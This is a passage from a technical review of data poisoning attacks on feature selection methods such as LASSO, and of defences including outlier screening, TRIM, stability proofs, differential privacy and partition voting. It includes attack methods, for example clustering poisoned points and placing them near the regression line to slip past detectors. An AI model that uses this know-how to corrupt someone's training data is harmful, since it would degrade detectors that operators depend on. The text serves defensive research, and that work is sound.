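An operator who wants to keep her feature selection method can try to remove the injected points before she runs it. In the simplest form of this defence, called sanitization, she scores every training point by how unusual it is and drops the points with the highest scores. The score can be the point's distance from the average of its class, its distance from its nearest neighbours, or its loss, which measures how badly a model trained on all the data fits the point. She must also choose a cut-off, and a strict one removes clean points too.

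### Catching a crude point and missing a moderate one

Suppose a detector counts two PDF keywords, A and B, on a scale from 0 to 1. LASSO has selected only A, and the detector's output is 2A − 1. Malicious files average 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, and 95% of them lie within 0.35 of that centre, so the operator removes any malicious file further away. To make LASSO select B, the attacker has to raise B's product with the residuals from 12 to above 20, as in the earlier example with 300 clean points.

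| Injected point, labelled malicious | Distance from centre | Squared error | Added to B's product | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude: A = 0, B = 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Moderate: A = 0.5, B = 0.5 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.5 | 17 |

The last column ignores the small changes that the injected points cause in the rest of the model. Screening by distance and a cut-off of 1.5 on the squared error both remove the crude point and keep the moderate one. Screening still helps the operator, because the attacker now needs a poisoning fraction of 5.4% instead of 1.6%. But if 150 of the clean files are malicious and the operator computes the centre from the poisoned data, the 17 injected points pull the centre towards themselves, which reduces their distance from it from 0.32 to 0.28.

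### How visible the LASSO attack is

The search that Xiao and colleagues used against LASSO has no term for detection, so it tends to push points to the edge of the permitted range, where they do the most damage. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that this makes the attack easy to defeat. They reimplemented it against LASSO on three public data sets: spam emails with 57 features, credit applications with 15, and the votes of members of the US Congress on 16 bills. For each data set they mixed two attack points with 40 honest ones and scored all 42 with four standard detectors:

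- A distance threshold uses the distance to the nearest known example.
- A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the honest data.
- An isolation forest splits the data at random and measures how quickly each point ends up alone.
- The local outlier factor compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours.

The first three detectors gave the attack points the highest scores on all three data sets, but the local outlier factor did not always.

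This is good evidence that the unmodified attack is conspicuous, but the permitted ranges in these data were often very wide. Neither the length of a run of capital letters in the spam data nor an applicant's income in the credit data has an upper limit. In the PDF experiment, a cap on keyword counts kept the attack points closer to the clean ones, but Frederickson and colleagues did not use the PDF files. A file with dozens of keywords at the cap would probably still stand out.

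Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, 2018) measured how much screening reduces the error. They trained a separate detector for each class on trusted examples, set the cut-off so that a chosen share of those examples would pass, then screened the poisoned data. The results below are for one of their simplest detectors, which measures each point's distance to the nearest of 20 randomly drawn trusted examples, with the cut-off set to pass 99% of trusted examples. The attacker added 20 points for every 100 clean ones, so 16.7% of the training data was poisoned.

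| | Spam emails | Handwritten 1 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 54 | 784 |
| Clean training points | 200 | 800 |
| Error without poison or screening | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| Error with poison, no screening | 19.5% | 39.1% |
| Error with poison, after screening | 11.6% | 7.0% |

Screening removed nearly all the damage on the emails and most of it on the digits. Only the digits test involved feature selection, because Paudice and colleagues set the LASSO penalty to zero for the emails. For the digits, they reported errors but not which pixels LASSO kept, so the selection may have changed more or less than the error suggests.

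The operator in this test also had as many trusted examples as clean training examples, 200 emails and 800 digits. If she had trained on the trusted digits alone, she could have expected an error of about 3.7%, lower than the 7.0% she got by screening. The defence makes more sense for an operator with few trusted examples and much new data, but Paudice and colleagues did not vary the proportion of trusted examples.

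They also found that screening works less well against attackers who only flip labels. At the same amount of poison, label flips on the spam data raised the error to 18.0%, and screening brought it down only to 14.9%. Without screening, an optimised attack does more harm than flipped labels, but here it did less harm after screening. A flipped point has the feature values of a real example, and where the two classes overlap, those values are not unusual for the wrong class either.

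### Adding a penalty for being conspicuous

An attacker who expects screening can take it into account. Frederickson and colleagues subtract a penalty from her objective, so that she maximises

W′ = W − φ Λ(x_c)

W is the damage as Xiao and colleagues define it, Λ measures how conspicuous the injected point x_c is, and φ sets how much the attacker cares about this. In the version they tested, Λ is zero while the point lies within a chosen distance of some clean point and infinite beyond it. The search proceeds as before but stops at this limit. They also tried a smoother penalty based on the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour. It jumps whenever a different point becomes the *k*-th nearest, and the search often got stuck, so they left it out of the main experiments.

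With the limit set to 1, in nearly all combinations of data set and detector the attack points no longer had the highest scores, and in most cases they scored far lower. Frederickson and colleagues measured how much less damage the attacker could do, using artificial data with two features, 50 clean points and one attack point, and averaging over 50 runs. Without screening, the single attack point reduced LASSO's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the operator removed points more than 1, 3 or 5 away from their nearest neighbour, the attacker could reduce accuracy only to 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9% respectively. Screening therefore prevented about three quarters of the damage, even though the attacker had planned for it.

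They conclude that a strict cut-off is better for the operator here, but the three results are too close together to show much. The attacker has more to lose from a wrong guess. If her limit is just below the operator's cut-off, she does as much damage as screening allows, but if it is above the cut-off, screening may remove all her points. Frederickson and colleagues found the same trade-off on the three real data sets, where points that did more damage also got higher outlier scores. They did not report which features LASSO selected, and there were only two to choose from.

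### Attacks that pass several detectors at once

Results on larger data sets are less encouraging. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five detectors, each of which removed the most extreme 5% of every class. One measured a point's distance from its class centre, and another measured the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. The slab detector measured distance from the centre only along the line joining the two class centres. The fourth used the point's loss, and the fifth measured how badly a few principal components described the point.

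Koh and colleagues added three poisoned points per 100 clean ones and raised the error of a support vector machine from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews. The error rose this much whichever of the five detectors the operator used. The same detectors stopped the older attacks the team tried. None of the classifiers in these tests selected features.

One of their methods is to put the poisoned points close together, so that each has near neighbours. The nine identical points that got a feature into the LASSO model earlier would pass the nearest-neighbour test because each has eight neighbours at distance zero. An operator could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. The model is also more likely to fit poisoned points that are tightly clustered, which lowers their loss, and the cluster draws the principal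 components towards it. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering does not weaken an attack on a support vector machine if the region of permitted points is fixed and is convex for each class. Two distinct points, one per class and repeated as often as needed, can then produce any model that a more varied attack could.

Clustering doesn't help against the class-centre and slab detectors, because a few points barely move a class average. Against these detectors, the attacker searches only the region that the detector accepts. To get past the loss detector, she can first choose decoy weights that misclassify many new examples but fit the clean training data fairly well. She then looks for permitted points that would make the operator's method learn those weights. The resulting model fits the poisoned points, so their loss is low. This approach is also fast. One version reached 17% error on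 the Enron data in 27 seconds, while following the gradient took 286 minutes.

The attacker in these tests knew the training data, the test data and the training method. When the operator used a different loss function or trained less thoroughly than the attacker expected, the loss detector prevented much of the damage, but the other four detectors did not. Koh and colleagues also found that, with class-centre screening, a stronger ridge penalty generally raised the error under attack. In the earlier experiments on tuning the penalty with trusted data, a stronger penalty had reduced the damage, but the poison there did not have to pass a detector, which may explain the difference. An operator who combines screening with a strong penalty can't assume they will get the full benefit of both.

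### Stealthy poisoning in regression

In regression the labels are numbers, so an attacker can shift a label slightly instead of flipping it. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) dismissed the class-centre and slab detectors as not viable, citing their failure on IMDB, and treated TRIM, a form of trimmed regression, as the state of the art. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) found that TRIM and several other defences often make the damage worse when the attacker is careful.

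Their attacker maximises α times the damage minus (1 − α) times the risk of detection, after rescaling the two so that neither dominates. With α = 1 she cares only about damage, and with α = 0.1 she cares mostly about staying hidden. The risk is lowest when the poisoned points all lie one standard deviation above the clean regression line, or all lie one standard deviation below it. If the errors are normally distributed, about a third of honest points lie further from the line than that. The poisoned points still pull the line towards them because they are all on the same side. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence the operator uses.

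The experiments covered four data sets:

| Data | Training points | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates on loans | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| House prices in Boston | 253 | 13 |
| Energy use of appliances | 9,868 | 16 |

Poisoning fractions went up to 45%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify such high fractions on the grounds that many sensors come from the same few suppliers, so one flaw may give an attacker access to a large share of them. This argument is less plausible for files that strangers upload to a malware site.

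They tested TRIM; Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors; and SEVER, which removes points with unusually large influence on the model. The less the attacker tried to hide, the more her points raised the error of an undefended model. Against her most aggressive points, some defences helped only at poisoning fractions below about 15% and did harm above that. Against her stealthiest points, most defences left the model with a higher error than no defence at all. In an artificial one-feature example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points at a fraction of about 24%, even though it was given the exact number of them. By then the poison had moved the fitted line so far that honest points could have larger errors than poisoned ones.

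Part of the harm may come from how many points the defences were set to reject. The operator has to choose this number for most of them, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used 40% throughout. When 10% of the training data is poisoned, a defence with this setting discards at least a third of the honest data, even if it removes every poisoned point.

Their own defence, BayesClean, doesn't need such a number. It fits a Bayesian regression, which gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation, and rejects points whose labels lie too far from the mean. Poison that doesn't match the honest data increases the standard deviation, so the accepted range widens as the attack grows. In the artificial example, BayesClean still filtered out the poison at a poison fraction of 30%. On the real data, it was competitive at low fractions and did better than most of the other defences above 20% to 30%.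 DUTI, which uses a small trusted set, also did well except on the house prices.

BayesClean is also strict. In the experiments it rejected every point more than half a standard deviation from the mean, which would be about 62% of the points in clean data with normal errors. The printed rule compares absolute values of the labels rather than distances from the mean, so the true share may differ. Nobody has yet reported an attack designed against BayesClean, and Koh and colleagues' results are a reason to withhold judgment until someone tests one. The experiments also used all the features and set the ridge penalty to zero, so they don't show how stealthy points would affect feature selection.

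### Whether to screen before or after selection

An operator who screens points before selecting features has to use all the features, which makes a point that is extreme in only one of them hard to find. If the independent features in the earlier outlier example are also normally distributed, the squared distance of an honest point from its centre averages *d*, for *d* features, with a standard deviation of √(2d). A value of 5 in one feature adds about 25 to an injected point's squared distance. That is more than five standard deviations with ten features, less than two with 100, and less than 0.2 with 10,000. The operator could check each feature separately, but most words in text are rare, so many honest documents are also extreme in some word.

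In Paudice and colleagues' tests, the local outlier factor did best on the 54 email features but worst on the 784 pixels, behind the simple distance detectors. On the pixels it left an error of 7.9% to 15.5%, depending on the cut-off, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating density in many dimensions.

Screening after selection avoids the problem of too many dimensions, but the attacker may have influenced which features remain. If she planted a feature, her points have unusual values in a column that the operator kept, and they may be easier to find than before. If she got a feature removed, the evidence is in a column that the operator has discarded. In the earlier LASSO example, 30 points with a single non-zero value and the opposite label removed a feature with a weight of 0.3. Without that column, the 30 points look like files that contain none of the selected keywords.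 Even if the operator finds the poison at this stage, repairing the damage requires selecting the features again.

The slab detector provides the closest experimental evidence of this danger, because it also relies on a reduced view of the data that the attacker can influence. When the class centres were known, the handwritten digits withstood every attack Steinhardt and colleagues tried. They then tested an operator who combined the slab with a limit on total distance but estimated the centres from data with 30 poisoned points per 100 clean ones. The researchers' attack raised the error to 40%. The poison moved one class centre and so rotated the line between the centres, which let points far on the wrong side pass the test. With five or fewer poisoned points per 100 clean ones, the researchers could still certify that the data were resilient. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses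 for Online Learning* (2019) avoids the problem by assuming that the operator builds her detector from clean initial data that the attacker can't corrupt.

Frederickson and colleagues and Paudice and colleagues both screened before fitting LASSO, which gives some evidence for that order, but only in terms of error and outlier scores. The case against screening after selection relies on reasoning supported by the slab result, since none of these studies compared the two orders on the same poisoned data. Statisticians who don't assume an attacker treat the order as a matter of choice. *Statistical Test for Feature Selection Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2024) lets the user arrange outlier removal and feature selection in a pipeline, or pick the best of several arrangements by cross-validation. With poisoned data, cross-validation could favour the arrangement that keeps the most poison,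 just as it could favour too low a penalty strength.

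## Selection methods designed for corrupted data

An operator can also change the selection method itself, so that a few bad rows have little influence on which features it keeps. Several such methods have proofs that also cover attacks nobody has tried. Each proof holds only up to a certain number of bad rows, and most rely on assumptions about the clean data.

### Trimming the correlations

A simple correlation filter multiplies each row's value for a feature by the row's response, adds up these products, and keeps the *k* features with the largest absolute sums. In *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013) modify this filter by dropping each feature's n₁ largest products in absolute value before adding up the rest. The operator sets n₁ to the largest number of corrupted rows she expects.

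Suppose eight honest points give these products:

- Useful feature: 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2
- Useless feature: 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1

The attacker adds two points, and the operator drops two products per feature.

| Products of each injected point (useful, useless) | Plain sums (useful, useless) | Trimmed sums (useful, useless) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.8, 0.0 | 1.7, 0.1 |
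| Crude: 0 and 4 | 2.8, 8.0 | 1.7, 0.0 |
| Careful: −0.35 and 0.35 | 2.1, 0.7 | 1.0, 0.75 |

Trimming defeats the crude attack completely. The careful attacker keeps her products smaller than some of those from clean data, so trimming removes clean products while leaving most of hers. The useful feature still scores highest, but by a smaller margin than without trimming.

The proof uses the fact that any injected product that survives is no larger than an honest product that the method dropped. The attacker can therefore shift a feature's sum by at most about 2n₁ times the largest honest product. With *n* honest points and *p* features, of which *k* matter, Chen and colleagues prove that the method very probably selects exactly the right features if

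n₁/n ≤ C / (√k · log p)

They don't give a value for the constant *C*, which also depends on how noisy the responses are. For 30 features out of 114, the limit is *C* times 3.9%, so the operator can't calculate how many files that is.

The proof also assumes that the response is a linear function of the relevant features plus noise, and that the honest feature values are independent, centred on zero, equally spread out and rarely extreme. PDF keywords such as /JavaScript and /JS violate the independence assumption because they usually occur together. Trimming can also remove a rare but useful keyword. If a keyword occurs in ten of 300 files, and all ten are malicious, an operator who drops the 15 largest products may discard all ten files that make it useful.

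The method takes little computation, since it only multiplies, sorts and adds. But when Jagielski and colleagues tried it on real data, it increased the prediction error by a factor of up to 63,087 compared with no defence, which they attribute to the method's assumptions. The method also uses each trimmed sum directly as the feature's weight, which makes sense only if the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, so it might have picked reasonable features but given them very poor weights. An operator could avoid this weighting problem by using trimming only to select features and then fitting the weights separately.

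*Robust Sparse Regression under Adversarial Corruption* (Chen, Caramanis and Mannor, 2013) also puts trimmed products into LASSO, and *Robust Elastic Net Regression* (Liu, 2015) does the same for the elastic net. Chen and colleagues prove that a single row with unlimited values can make any method from a broad class select the wrong features. The class includes LASSO and its Huber version, which limits the influence of large errors. The attacker invents a false model that uses other features, then adds a row with huge values for those features, zeros for the true ones, and the response that the false model predicts. Every model that uses only the true features then has an enormous error on that row. Capping the feature values prevents this attack.

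The task is much easier if the attacker can change only the responses. *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression* (Karmalkar and Price, 2018) shows that, for normally distributed features, a method based on absolute errors can estimate the weights even if the attacker changes up to about 23.9% of the responses. *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (2018) presents the first efficient method for which the tolerable fraction of completely arbitrary rows doesn't shrink as the number of relevant features grows. This method also needs strong assumptions about how the clean data are distributed.

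### Trimming rows during the fit

TRIM, the method of Jagielski and colleagues, drops whole rows while it fits the model. The operator has to tell it how many of the training points are poisoned. If that leaves *n* clean ones, TRIM works as follows:

1. Pick *n* points at random and fit LASSO or another linear model to them.
2. Calculate the error of every training point under this model, and keep the *n* points with the smallest errors.
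3. Fit the model to those points, and repeat from the second step until the loss stops changing.

A point that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next, and LASSO selects its features again each time.

TRIM always stops, but possibly at a poor choice of points. The proof of its accuracy assumes it finds the best possible choice. Suppose the attacker adds αn points. The *n* clean points are one possible choice, so the best choice has a total loss no higher than the clean model's total loss on those points. At least (1 − α)n of the chosen points are clean, so the average squared error on those is at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's loss. At a poisoning fraction of 16.7%, where α is 0.2, this factor is 1.25.

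Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates, and house prices, with 1,400 records from each and poisoning fractions of 4% to 20%. Without a defence, their strongest attack changed LASSO's predicted dose by at least 139% for half of the patients. With TRIM, LASSO's error was at most 1% higher than without poisoning on all three data sets, and TRIM took about 0.02 seconds on the house prices.

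Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later designed an attack that made TRIM do more harm than good by placing poisoning points close to the regression line. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports that robust regression models can't withstand targeted attacks on high-dimensional data, where operators most need feature selection.

Even a low error doesn't guarantee the right features. Chen and colleagues analysed an exhaustive search that tries every combination of *n* points and *k* features and returns the one with the lowest squared error, which is TRIM's objective with a fixed number of features in place of the penalty. They proved that when the noise is as strong as the signal, an attacker can defeat the search with a number of injected points proportional to *n*/*k*. For 30 features, the inequalities in their proof require about 12 injected points per 100 clean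 ones (a poisoning fraction of 11%). The injected points have zeros for all the true features and fit one false feature perfectly. The search keeps them, discards the same number of clean points, and replaces a true feature with the false one. Because the model still has 29 of the 30 true features, its error on clean data need not rise much.

*Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that trims the data twice. It assumes that a few combinations of features describe the clean data well. The method first looks for the *n* rows that a few combinations can describe best, then runs a trimmed regression on those combinations. The version with proofs has to try every subset of rows, so the practical version alternates between fitting and trimming, as TRIM does. On artificial data with 400 rows and ten underlying combinations, the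 method found every bad row when there were at most 190, while an older method began to fail at about 20.

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on web domains described by 91 features, using the attack by Xiao and colleagues. Ridge regression's accuracy fell sharply after 4,000 poisoned samples, while the new method's accuracy stayed almost perfect until there were more than 10,000. They give these as 22% and 55% of the training data, apparently by dividing by the 18,000 samples in the data set. If all 18,000 were clean and the poisoned samples were added to them, the fractions would be 18% and 36%. The attack was not designed to get past the method's trimming. The method also combines features without dropping any, so the operator still has to measure all 91.

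### When LASSO's selection stays the same

Smith and Thakurta (2013), in *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments*, studied when ordinary LASSO is already robust. They call a selection *k*-stable on a data set if adding or removing any *k* rows leaves the selected set unchanged. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) had shown that LASSO is unstable in the worst case, so their theorem needs conditions:

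- The response is a linear function of *s* features plus noise, and the weights of those features are well away from zero.
- No relevant feature is nearly a combination of the other relevant ones.
- The relevant features predict the irrelevant ones only weakly.
- λ is at least twice as large as any product with the residuals that noise alone gives an irrelevant feature.
- Feature values lie between −1 and 1, and responses between −s and s.

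The stability proof changes *k* rows and refits LASSO using only the features it had selected before. Because the size of each row is limited, the weights move too little for any of them to reach zero. The products of the other features started well below λ, and changing *k* rows can't raise them to it. The refitted model therefore satisfies the entry condition for every feature, which makes it LASSO's solution on the changed data.

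The earlier example with 100,000 irrelevant features lacked this gap because about six of them came close to the threshold of 25. Under the theorem, λ would have to be at least 68, which would exclude the irrelevant features but also any useful feature too weak to pass the higher threshold.

The theorem also needs a great deal of data. Even if the relevant features are completely uncorrelated, two of its conditions require

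√(n log p) ≥ 4ks²/σ and √n ≥ 32σ√(s log p)

where σ measures the noise. Multiplying them gives n ≥ 128·k·s^(5/2). With five relevant features, the operator needs about 7,200 rows for every row she wants to tolerate, and with 30 she needs about 631,000. Constants in proofs of this kind are often pessimistic, and LASSO may be stable on much smaller data sets. Smith and Thakurta also show that limiting the influence of large errors reduces the amount of data required when many features are relevant.

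An operator can run one such test on the data she has, including any poison in it. If the data pass the test for *k* rows, removing any *k* rows, including the attacker's, would leave the selection unchanged. The test requires values within the limits but no assumption about where the data came from. However, it also requires the LASSO penalty λ to exceed 16ks², which is 14,400 for one row and 30 features. With 300 PDF files, features between 0 and 1, and labels of ±1, no feature's inner product with the labels can exceed 300, so LASSO would select no features at that penalty.

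### Limiting the influence of each record

Smith and Thakurta were interested in stability for the sake of privacy. A selection that stays the same when any one patient's record is removed reveals little about that patient. Differential privacy makes this precise for methods that involve some randomness. If D and D′ differ by one record, a method A has to satisfy

P(A(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ O) + δ

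for every set of outcomes O, where ε and δ are small numbers. O could be all selections that leave out the JavaScript keyword, so the same inequality limits what an attacker can achieve by adding one file. For *k* files, one applies it *k* times, which gives a factor of e^(kε).

Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is small enough to ignore, and the method drops the keyword with 1% probability on clean data. That probability is at most 1.6% with five injected files and at most 4.5% with 15. With 75 files, the upper limit is about 1,800 times the original 1%, which is above 100% and so rules nothing out. The guarantee depends on the number of injected files, not their share of the data.

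The simplest private method in the paper counts how many rows would have to change to make the selection unstable, then adds random noise to that count. It releases the selected features only if the noisy count is above log(1/δ)/ε, and otherwise releases nothing. For ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, the selection must remain stable under about 184 changed rows to have a 99% chance of release. Computing the exact count can also take far too long, because it may require checking every possible set of changes.

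*Feature Selection from Differentially Private Correlations* (2024) reports that few earlier papers dealt with private feature selection and that most of their methods were computationally infeasible. It ranks features by their correlation with the response and chooses the top *k* privately. *Differentially Private High-dimensional Variable Selection via Integer Programming* (2025) uses an optimisation method to choose among subsets of features. The random noise in both methods can make the operator miss good features even when nobody is attacking.

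### Voting over separate parts

An operator can get a guarantee without any assumption about the clean data by splitting the data and holding a vote. Suppose she divides 3,000 points into 30 parts of about 100, runs LASSO separately on each part, and keeps every feature selected in at least 16 parts. Five points injected by an attacker can affect at most five parts, so no feature can gain or lose more than five votes.

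| Votes on clean data | Possible votes after the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 17 to 27 | Always selected |
| 12 | 7 to 17 | Selected or not, depending on the attack |
| 10 | 5 to 15 | Never selected |

The operator sees only the votes after the attack, but she can use them to bound the votes each feature would have had on clean data. A feature with 21 or more votes would have had at least 16, and one with 10 or fewer would have had at most 15. She can treat the features in between as uncertain.

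Each point's part must depend only on the point itself. For example, she could assign each file by a number calculated from its contents. If she instead sorted the files and cut the list into 30 pieces, one injected file could push many others into different parts. She must also scale the features and choose λ separately within each part, or use settings fixed in advance. If she tuned λ on all the data, one injected point could affect all 30 selections.

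Stability selection, a common statistical method, also counts how often LASSO selects each feature, but it uses overlapping random subsamples, each typically half the data. A random half excludes all five injected points only about once in 32 draws. The attacker can therefore influence about 97% of the votes, so counting them gives no comparable guarantee.

Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for classifiers. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains a classifier on each of several separate parts of the training data and labels a new input by a vote of the classifiers. Jia and colleagues do the same with random subsamples. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) extends the approach to predicting numbers. The counting argument carries over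 directly to votes on individual features across separate parts, but no such method seems to have been published.

The closest result is another method by Smith and Thakurta, which counts votes for entire feature sets. It draws random subsamples but limits how many can contain the same row, which limits how many votes each row can change. *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression* (Kifer, Smith and Thakurta, 2012) gave an earlier method for private feature selection that needed more data. The newer method still needs a lot of data and computation. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, each subsample contains about one row in 4,400. For subsamples of 300 rows, the operator would need 1.3 million rows and more than 500 million runs of LASSO.

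### Adversarial LassoNet

*Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) aims to make feature selection in neural networks more stable. It builds on LassoNet, a network with an extra direct connection from each feature to the output. The network can use a feature only if that feature's direct weight is not zero, so a penalty on the direct weights selects features for the whole network. For each training example, the new method finds the small change to the feature values that would increase the loss fastest. It then trains on a mixture of the original and changed examples, keeping the original labels.

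These changes represent small measurement errors in genuine examples, or mild attempts at evasion. An attacker who injects a point, however, chooses all its values and its label. Adversarial LassoNet would treat the point as genuine and train the network to give the attacker's label to it and to similar inputs.

The researchers did not inject poisoned points in any of the experiments. The closest test used images of digits whose colour helped to predict the label during training but was misleading afterwards. The researchers measured the overlap between the features selected in different runs by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either set. The overlap rose from 0.456 with LassoNet to 0.519 with the new method, and accuracy on the misleading images rose from 47.3% to 51.7%. These improvements are modest, and no attacker had optimised the misleading feature.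 On another data set, training with the new method took 472 seconds instead of 215.

On 87 samples from a lung cancer screening study, the new method reached 76.4% accuracy with 256 features, compared with 72.1% for LassoNet with 119. When both methods kept about 120 features, the new method did slightly worse.

### Guarantees compared with real attack sizes

Xiao and colleagues made LASSO's selection almost random with at most 15 points injected among 300 files. Applied to that attack, the guarantees come to the following:

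| Method | Guarantee against 15 points among 300 |
|---|---|
| Trimmed correlations | Unknown, because the constant has no stated value and keywords are not independent |
| TRIM | The error factor is at most 1.05 for the best choice of points, with no limit on changes to the selection |
| LASSO's own stability | None, because the theorem needs thousands of files per injected point |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.1 | A 1% risk rises to at most 4.5%, but the stability-based method would almost always release nothing |
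| Voting | Possible with 31 parts, each with fewer than ten files |

LASSO could hardly learn anything from ten files with 114 keywords. More data would let the operator use larger parts, but the larger the parts, the smaller the poisoning fraction she can tolerate. Even a feature that every part selects is safe only if the attacker reaches fewer than half of the parts. With parts of 100 points, the limit is about 0.5% of the data, whether the operator has 3,000 points or three million. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes used 1%, and the attacks on mutual-information filters used 6.9% to 46%.

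A vote could still protect a detector trained on many files if the attacker can upload only a few. Five poisoned files among 3,000 give a poisoning fraction of 0.17%, and an operator can make larger attacks harder by limiting how many files she accepts from each source.

Guarantees that hold only for a limited number of corrupted rows don't help against an attacker who changes every row slightly, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues. Such an attack affects every subset of the data used in a vote, and there may be no row with an unusually large product or error for trimming to remove. Adversarial LassoNet trains on similar small changes, but it applies them to data the attacker has already altered.
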